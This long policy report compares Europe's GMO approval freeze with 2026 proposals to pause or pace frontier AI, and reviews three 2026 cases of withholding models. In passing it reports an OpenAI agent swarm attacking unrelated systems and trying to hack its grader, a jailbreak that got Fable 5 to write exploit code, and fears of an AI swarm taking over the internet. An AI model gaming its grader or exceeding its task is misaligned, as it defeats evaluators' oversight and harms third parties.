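| Country | Notifications, 1991–2001 | Notifications, October 2002 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| France | More than 500 | 73 |
| Italy | 272 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 209 | 6 |
| Spain | 180 | 162 |
| Whole EU | 1,687 | 431 |

The second period is only half as long as the first, so Spain's annual rate rose, while trials almost disappeared in Italy and the United Kingdom. The Spanish figure is inflated because Spain required a new notification each year. But Spain also had about 43% of the EU total by a fairer measure in the Commission's study, which multiplied the number of sites by the years each trial lasted.

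Spain was also the one EU country where farmers were growing a GM crop commercially, and its public was among the most favourable to GM food. This supports the idea that research follows expected sales. An EU-wide halt to approvals can't by itself explain why trials vanished in some countries and not in others.

In a survey for the Commission's 2008 study, member states reported that vandalism had ended many trials early. Small companies were probably the least able to pay for fences and guards, or to start again.

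The switch to the new law also reduced the number of trials. By April 2003, 12 of the 15 member states had missed the deadline for putting the 2001 directive into national law, and nobody had filed a notification under it in 2002. Part of the 2002 low therefore came from the change of rules and would have happened even if ministers had been approving crops.

Trials recovered only a little after the freeze ended, which suggests the freeze was not the only problem. Trial notifications rose from 56 in 2002 to 111 in 2007, but about 30 of the 2007 notifications came from countries that had joined the EU since 2004. The older members filed around 80, less than a third of their 1998 total. The recovery also began before the first new approval in May 2004, perhaps because companies expected the new rules.

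But approvals for cultivation never really restarted, and the best-known company departures came years later. In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced it would move its plant science business to the United States. Policy Options' *Is Canada's agricultural regulatory system competitive* (2017), an article arguing for lighter regulation, puts the loss at several hundred European jobs and attributes the move to regulatory delays, including the long wait for approval of BASF's Amflora potato. BASF said at the time that consumers, farmers and politicians in much of Europe did not accept the technology. It already had approval for Amflora by then, so delay alone can't explain the move.

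In July 2013, Monsanto said it would withdraw its pending requests to grow new GM crops in the EU, citing a lack of commercial prospects. The requests covered maize, a soybean and a sugar beet (Genetic Literacy Project, *Monsanto to drop all requests for new GM crops in EU*, 2013).

Part of the shortage of new crops had causes outside Europe. In the United States, crops with improved food or industrial qualities fell from around 30% of field trials in 1995 to 17% in 2001, and total trials fell by about a quarter between 2002 and 2007. According to Sauter's *Käme die Agro-Gentechnik zu sich*, a report for the German parliament's technology assessment office concluded that expectations for these more ambitious crops had largely gone unmet. Testbiotech's *Future of transgenic plants a thing of the past* (2022) reports that 2021 was the first year in which companies filed no new applications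 to import GM plants into the EU. The institute, which is critical of GM crops, thinks one reason is that developers had produced hardly any really new traits for decades.

These facts suggest the freeze was not to blame for everything, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because Europe's policies also affected research elsewhere. In 2004 Monsanto stopped trying to sell its herbicide-resistant wheat after importing countries objected and American wheat growers feared losing their export markets. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rethinking the Regulation of Bioengineered Crops* blames European restrictions for India halting research on GM basmati rice and for Uganda stopping its funding of GM bananas. The institute campaigns for lighter regulation, and it infers Europe's role partly from the timing. Still, if Europe's refusal to buy also made American developers more cautious,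 the United States is not a clean comparison. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues argue in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (2015) that regulation has confined GM technology mostly to feed and fibre and kept it almost entirely out of food.

The freeze and the legal uncertainty around it probably explain a good part of the collapse in trials between 1998 and 2002, since trials fell in Europe but not in the United States. They explain much less of what happened after 2004, when the continuing deadlock over cultivation, weak demand and the difficulty of inventing new traits were probably more important. None of these studies can show what percentage of the decline any one cause explains.

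### What did Europe forgo?

The largest recent estimate of lost benefits concerns the climate. In *Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation*, Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim (2022) calculated that if European farmers grew GM varieties of five major crops as widely as American farmers do, greenhouse gas emissions would fall by the equivalent of 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 7.5% of EU farm emissions in 2017. Most of the saving would come from higher European yields, which would give farmers elsewhere less reason to clear forest and grassland.

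The estimate's accuracy depends on its assumption about yields. A panel of the US National Academies reviewed more than 900 publications in 2016 and concluded that GM crops had generally been profitable for the farmers who adopted them. But it found no sign in national American data that they had made maize, cotton or soybean yields grow faster. Insect-resistant crops mostly protect yields where pests are bad, so the gain would vary a lot between European regions.

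The estimate also measures the cost of Europe going without GM crops indefinitely. Europe would not have reached American levels of planting in the few years the freeze lasted, so the freeze alone must have cost much less.

Another common figure is about pesticide research. Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth, in *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important*, write that Europe's share of global agricultural research investment fell from a third in 1995 to less than 8% in 2014, and they blame its precautionary regulation. But their source is an industry page that covers only research on chemical crop protection. Pesticide companies may have moved research for some of the same reasons as seed companies, but the figure can't show how much GM research Europe lost.

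Defenders of Europe's choice reply that it also avoided problems. In 2003, 73% of the world's GM cropland grew plants whose only engineered trait was herbicide tolerance. Farmers could spray a whole field without killing these crops, and weeds in the Americas have since evolved resistance to glyphosate, the most widely used herbicide. Europe had an extra reason for caution with oilseed rape and beet, which can pass their genes to wild relatives growing nearby. This concern does not apply to maize, which has no wild relatives in Europe. A study for Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament that opposes deregulating GM plants, covers resistant weeds and insects, farmers' choice of seed, and seed companies' market power.

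Europe also kept a large market for non-GM food. This has some value to shoppers who want that food and to conventional and organic farmers, who would otherwise have had to keep their harvests separate from their neighbours' GM crops. Estimates like the climate one don't include this value, which is hard to price because many people bought non-GM food without thinking about it.

Europe kept importing GM soy for its livestock, which weakens the point about herbicides. European farmers avoided the resistant weeds, but in the Americas those weeds spread in some fields that grew feed for European animals.

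## Which AI pauses have been proposed, and do any stop only releases?

None of the main proposals to pause or slow AI would stop only releases. Campaigners in 2023 wanted to halt training. Most proposals from 2026 restrict either training or the use of new models in AI research, and the broadest would stop development, sale and investment together. The closest to a release pause is an idea from an online forum to have each company leave a minimum gap between releases. Some American bills would let the government keep certain models off the market, but a model that met the conditions could go on sale immediately.

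### From a halt to a slower pace

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety rules. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not stop quickly. Developers kept training bigger models, and no government imposed a moratorium.

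Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 made little sense because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models at that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risks, because researchers can learn a lot from current models about what can go wrong.

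By June 2026, Anthropic had already changed its tone, saying the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Scientific American reported that the company suggested a "global coordination mechanism", loosely modelled on arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. The company gave few specifics.

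A month later, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it did not ask anyone to stop anything. It argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together.

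Amodei's essay followed in September. It worried him that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. He was also worried by a swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader judging their performance. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

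Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training.

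### Speed limits on training and research

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added more detail in November, outlining a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and control the overall pace of frontier development.

The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company could not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which he said was enough to prevent a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, though the company might lengthen it. The limit applies only to this internal use, so a company could still sell a model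 to the public on the day it was ready.

Amodei also wants the US government to be able to temporarily halt development of the most advanced systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. This seems to conflict with his November essay, where he calls pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. The two positions are compatible if he means that the government should be able to stop particular projects for safety reasons, but not the whole field. Even so, a power to halt training would be much stronger than a waiting period, and a government less sympathetic to Anthropic could use it in ways he would dislike.

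OpenAI's proposal would limit training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the company's measurements of pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts unseen text. He argued that companies should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

To calculate the loss, developers split a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. The loss is the average of these values, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A lower loss means better prediction.

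Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone was a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. He expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7, but said he did not know what they would be.

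The measure is simple, but companies can't easily compare their scores. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 600 on the same passage. A model that splits the passage into 300 tokens has an average loss of 2.0 per token, while one that splits it into 400 has an average of 1.5. The second model looks closer to the limit, although it predicts the passage no better.

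A company could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss on any text with a Z is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch such a crude trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily with a shared set of test data.

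More seriously, the limit covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 149 on a capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward good outputs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress over that period.

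In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's objections, companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, though they think other proposals are better and would also limit research into more efficient training methods.

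### Stopping development altogether

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a far stricter bill on 23 September 2026. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Penalties could reach 20 years in prison.

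The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion would be hard to apply, since models already beat people at many mental tasks and nobody has agreed on how many would meet the definition. The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, though employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it.

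Six days later, civil society groups went further still. Their statement, printed in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), calls for an immediate worldwide halt to the development, deployment, sale and financing of frontier AI. The halt would last until five conditions were met:

- Independent assessors certify models before release, against internationally agreed standards that include working shutdown mechanisms.
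- Companies disclose their spending on safety, their serious incidents and their failed tests.
- Companies carry out human rights and environmental checks, and they and their executives face civil and criminal liability.
- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun containment.
- Governments impose strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

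Each condition addresses a real concern, but together they could take many years to meet. The liability rules that European governments demanded during the GMO freeze took effect only three years after it ended. The groups want liability rules that cover the whole AI industry, and international standards that countries would first have to agree on. The halt would probably be indefinite in practice.

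### Proposals that act at the point of release

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and would forbid them to deploy a model until they complied. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Like Europe's GMO law, the bill acts at the point of release, but it only requires developers to take part in the tests, so a company that cooperated could release its model whatever the tests found.

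The Sanders-Casar bill is a closer match, because after the initial pause every advanced system would need approval. An approval requirement can turn into a release pause without a new law, as Europe's did for GMOs. An American agency could produce the same result by leaving applications undecided, either because it was understaffed or because its leaders feared blame for a dangerous model.

A confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October 2026, would allow releases by default. The government could block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The government would have to make a case against each model, so it could not hold back all new models at once. The EU's AI Act makes developers of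 the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks, but it also lets them release models without prior approval.

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes nearest to a pure limit on releases. Companies would agree on a minimum time between frontier releases by the same company and lengthen it in small steps. The rule would cover only the first public deployment of a model above an agreed capability or compute threshold, so small updates would not count. If a developer outside the agreement did not slow down, the companies could shorten the interval again. Because the companies would slow down together, none would lose much ground to the others at any step. The proposal has no official backer, but it has a sensible rule for updates, which any release pause would need.

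The table sorts the proposals by what they would stop.

| Proposer and date | What would stop | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Expiry |
| Pachocki of OpenAI, November 2026 | Training beyond an agreed pretraining loss | No fixed period | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI |
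| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet; signatories want tools to slow automated AI research | Not set | Not set |
| Amodei of Anthropic, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days for each model | Expiry |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Development of the most advanced AI; superintelligence permanently | No fixed period | Federal safety rules |
| Civil society groups, September 2026 | Development, release, sale and financing | No fixed period | Five conditions |
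| Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025 | Release by developers that avoid federal testing | Until the developer complies | Taking part in the tests |
| *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* | Each company's next frontier release | An agreed interval | Expiry; companies could also shorten the interval |

Anthropic has also voluntarily paused the general release of its new frontier models. It delayed pretraining its next model at the same time, so it did not hold back only releases.

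### Why most proposals target research

Most of these writers worry about a danger that arises before release. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times reported. In one experiment described in Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement*, Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for about as long as two human researchers and improved performance by 97%, compared with the researchers' 23%. Neither result shows that AI can run a laboratory without people. But if self-improvement is the main risk, a rule that still allows internal use does not address it.

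Many people who want to slow AI research also want its products. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, as saying that almost everyone who signed the July statement wants better chatbots, doctors and science to spread, but doesn't want superintelligence in 2027. A release pause would do nearly the opposite of what the signatories asked for, because the public would wait for useful tools while the research continued.

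One plan would do the opposite of a release pause, stopping research while letting sales continue and perhaps grow. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models, for instance by setting a minimum share for outside customers.

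Larsen and colleagues add that a delay between finishing a model and releasing it creates an "overhang", capability that nobody outside the company has seen and that reaches the public all at once when the delay ends. Limits on training also create overhangs, as companies find better methods that they can't yet use. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the later rush does more damage than the extra time did good. For a release pause, that depends on whether anyone used the time to prepare for the models awaiting release.

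Commercial interest may also influence which ideas company leaders find practical, even if they are sincere. Companies make money from releases, so a waiting period on internal use costs them less in the short run than a halt to new products.

### The case for stopping releases

A release pause would be much easier to check than any limit on research, because a company can't sell a model to millions of people without outsiders noticing. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, because without them nobody outside the company can tell what it is training or how it uses its own models. Governments have no such evaluators at most companies, but a release pause could begin while governments were still recruiting them.

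Enforcement would still have gaps. A company could quietly give a model to a few partners, or keep it in-house and sell what the model produced, such as software or drug designs. During the GMO freeze, companies used a similar gap to sell oil from GM crops. A release pause would need a rule on whether selling a model's output counts as releasing the model.

A release-only pause would also protect safety research, which a development pause could damage. In opposing the 2023 letter, Amodei argued that researchers need capable models to learn how such models fail. Under a release pause, a company's safety staff could keep studying its newest models, while a strict halt to training would leave them with ageing ones. Academics and independent testers would benefit less, because they would lose access to new models unless the law made an exception.

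The best argument for pausing only releases is about misuse and disruption. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof proposes that a slowdown should act at the layer where the risk arises, which is mostly release for fraud, cyberattacks by customers and sudden job losses. The civil society groups list mass fraud, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs among harms that are already happening. A pause on releases would not undo those harms, but it would give schools, employers and security teams time to adapt to a stable set of tools.

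A release pause would also be easier to reverse than a halt to training, since research teams and computing centres would still be working when it ended. But it might still reduce research, because companies fund it partly in expectation of sales, and European companies cut back their field trials during the GMO freeze.

The argument for a development pause is strongest for dangers that arise inside the company, such as loss of control and theft of a model's weights. A release pause may even make these worse by keeping the most capable models where few people can examine them. To reduce both these dangers and those that come from release, a release pause makes more sense alongside a waiting period and embedded evaluators than instead of them. Neither Amodei's waiting period nor Pachocki's limit would stop a company from selling a dangerous model it had already built.

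### Too self-serving or too weak?

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or using fear to get rules that would help it and hurt smaller rivals. Amodei's proposals revived the complaint. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), a conservative commentary, asks who would benefit most from his rules. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) argues that a pause is convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, because that revenue would continue while its competitors stood still.

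Anthropic can answer part of the charge that its campaign exists to help itself. It supported California's 2025 law on frontier AI, whose heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also committed unilaterally to embedded evaluators and a 14-day waiting period. OpenAI, its main rival, has proposed limits of its own, which is hard to explain if the whole campaign exists to help Anthropic. But investors did not seem to think Anthropic was making a great sacrifice. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delays, though they had fallen below their listing price a week earlier, so the rise may have had other causes.

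The charge is stronger against a release pause than against a waiting period. A waiting period most hurts the company that would have gained most from its newest model. Under a release pause, the models already on sale would keep their customers, and a newcomer with a better model could not enter the market. MON810 maize, which the EU approved shortly before the GMO freeze, still has no rival GM crop in European fields. A government could reduce the incumbents' advantage by letting smaller developers release models no more capable than those already on sale.

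The civil society groups make the opposite complaint, that companies go back to accelerating after each warning while governments discuss future rules, so voluntary commitments are not enough. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company also faces growing criticism from AI safety advocates who were once its closest allies.

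Critics have good grounds, because Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and Anthropic adopted one of 14. He wants a law because a company that waited three months while its rivals waited none would fall behind, but that also shows how little a voluntary wait can do. The draft bill drew harsher criticism, with opponents calling it autocratic and saying it let technology firms decide how many deaths were acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Any law that blocks some models and allows others needs a threshold, so the objection to having a number at all is weak, but there is a much stronger objection to letting a company with models to sell propose it.

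## What happened in 2026 when frontier models were held back?

Between April and July 2026, three decisions each kept frontier models from the general public for between 12 days and nine weeks. Anthropic made one by itself, the US government imposed another, and OpenAI agreed to the last at the government's request. Each amounted to a small release pause on one company's newest models, since research continued throughout. They are the closest thing to a test for AI, though they can't show how a long, industry-wide halt would go.

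| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic | US Commerce Department | OpenAI, after two White House offices asked |
| Legal basis | None needed | Export-control letter | None cited |
| Who kept access | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | No customers for two weeks, then some US organisations | About 20 companies at first |
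| Dates | 7 April to 9 June | 12 June to 1 July | 26 June to 8 July |
| Length | 63 days | 19 days | 12 days |
| What ended it | Release of a newer model with safeguards | A new safeguard, after which the government lifted the controls | Government approval |

### Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview back

Claude Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that turned out to be extremely good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the 244-page model card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) that Anthropic published with it. The card was the company's first for a model that customers could not buy.

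Anthropic gave the model to defenders instead. The launch partners in its *Project Glasswing* included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It added about 150 organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

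Even with so few users, access may have been hard to control. Anthropic was soon investigating a report that someone had accessed the model without permission through an outside vendor, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic's Mythos*.

The restriction partly ended on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to vetted defenders. Anthropic had used the delay to build the safeguards that let it sell the model, doubling the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

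### What defenders did with the nine weeks

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's programme update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as a comparable scan with an older Claude model had found in version 148.

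Fixing the flaws went much more slowly, at least in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By the same date Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and the Cloud Security Alliance counted only 97 confirmed patches. Progress now depended on how fast people could work. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported a total of over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which staff had reviewed about 6,000.

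Critics think the programme mostly made work for maintainers. The most critical tally, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in early November, with 217 marked as fixed and 1,654 as duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

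Comparing 217 with 37,966 is unfair, though, because most of the findings were candidates that nobody had checked. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the same numbers, adds that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits fixes that Microsoft or Cisco makes to its own products. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* gave newer figures of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. Of these, 629, or about one in eight, were confirmed as patched nearly eight months after the programme began.

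The nine weeks probably helped companies like Mozilla and Cloudflare a lot, because they had staff ready to act on what the model found. Smaller projects got long lists of possible bugs and little time to deal with them. A longer restriction would have helped them only as fast as people could check and patch the code, which Anthropic's own figures suggest takes years.

### The Commerce Department's order

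Anthropic received a government directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script testing Fable 5 every minute, which got its last successful reply just before 9:59 pm (Willison 2026). It then got an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8, an older model.

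The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

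Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could have repeated the tests.

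The legal basis was thin. The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out why this fitted badly:

- The regulation that the letter cited covers military-intelligence users from a list of countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter restricted all foreign nationals.
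- Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it, but only if the technology is actually released to that person. Someone using Fable 5 over the internet never sees its weights or code, only its answers.
- The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service that its export rules do not cover.

The department's best reply would be that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on huge numbers of its answers, a practice Anthropic itself has complained about. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that this would be enough, since the rules do not count software as released just because someone could laboriously reverse-engineer it. The government had also made its case harder in May 2025 by rescinding a Biden-era rule that would have created an export category for model weights.

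Anthropic negotiated, and on 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

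Anthropic had used the time to train a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stopped the technique in the Amazon report over 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find.

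The order led to a fix for one jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, and to the start of a standard that might have prevented the dispute. Both sides could have used a shared scale to argue about whether the Amazon finding was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model.

### OpenAI agrees to wait

The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before it went on sale. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had planned an open launch but instead began a preview for about 20 companies on 26 June.

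Accounts differ on how much control the government had over access. OpenAI's blog post *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes the participants as trusted partners whose names the company had "shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participants. Quartz (2026) described a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer. The memo is better evidence than the blog post because Altman had less reason to be diplomatic with employees.

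During the preview, outside experts kept trying to break OpenAI's safeguards, and the company asked partners where the safeguards were blocking legitimate work. OpenAI also objected to the arrangement, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. On 8 July the government cleared a broad launch. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published anything showing what officials learned in those 12 days.

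### Did research stop, and how soon did rivals catch up?

Research did not stop in any of the three cases. Anthropic finished Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while keeping Mythos Preview off the market. In October it wrote that it had spent the previous six months using its latest models to scan important software, so internal use continued too.

Of these decisions, only the June directive restricted use inside a company, because it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the two models. It did not restrict training or the company's other models, and Anthropic kept testing Fable 5 and building its new classifier. OpenAI's announcement limited which customers could use GPT-5.6 and mentioned no limits on its own staff. None of these companies held back research until later in the year, when Anthropic delayed a training run.

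Holding back Mythos Preview gave defenders a lead of at most about 11 weeks before another company had a comparable model. OpenAI offered a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted security teams, about a month after Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, followed on 26 June, 80 days after Mythos Preview. It performed about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text.

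The other two cases achieved even less, because a halt on one company's model mostly moves its customers to competitors. GPT-5.6 was released two weeks into Fable 5's absence, though only to the chosen partners. Fable 5 returned five days into the GPT-5.6 preview, so people still waiting for GPT-5.6 could use a rival model of roughly the same strength.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI ten days before the directive to Anthropic. Much of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, concerns cybersecurity, including a clearinghouse where government and industry share software flaws and coordinate patches. The part about new models works like this:

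1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

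The 30 days come before the release to partners, which could be well before the public launch. The order doesn't set a length for the partners' head start, so the total wait could be longer than 30 days.

All of this is voluntary on paper. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security argues that such a requirement would have been unlawful without an existing statute or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked it.

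The order required agencies to design the detailed framework within 60 days. They did, but the White House decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People briefed on the document described some of it for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer doesn't release) that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, companies would store models in high-security environments, log who used them and limit employees' access.

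That last requirement could matter most. If it applies to the developer's own staff, the review would restrict internal use for a month, which a release pause would not do. But officials asked companies to submit models that were close to finished, so staff could presumably have used earlier versions for months before the review.

The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. There may be good political reasons for this, but officials could not withdraw an open-weight model the way they withdrew Fable 5.

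### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration is in effect licensing frontier models. He first made the case in August in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He returned to it in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, with a list of things the public still doesn't know, including which models the framework covers.

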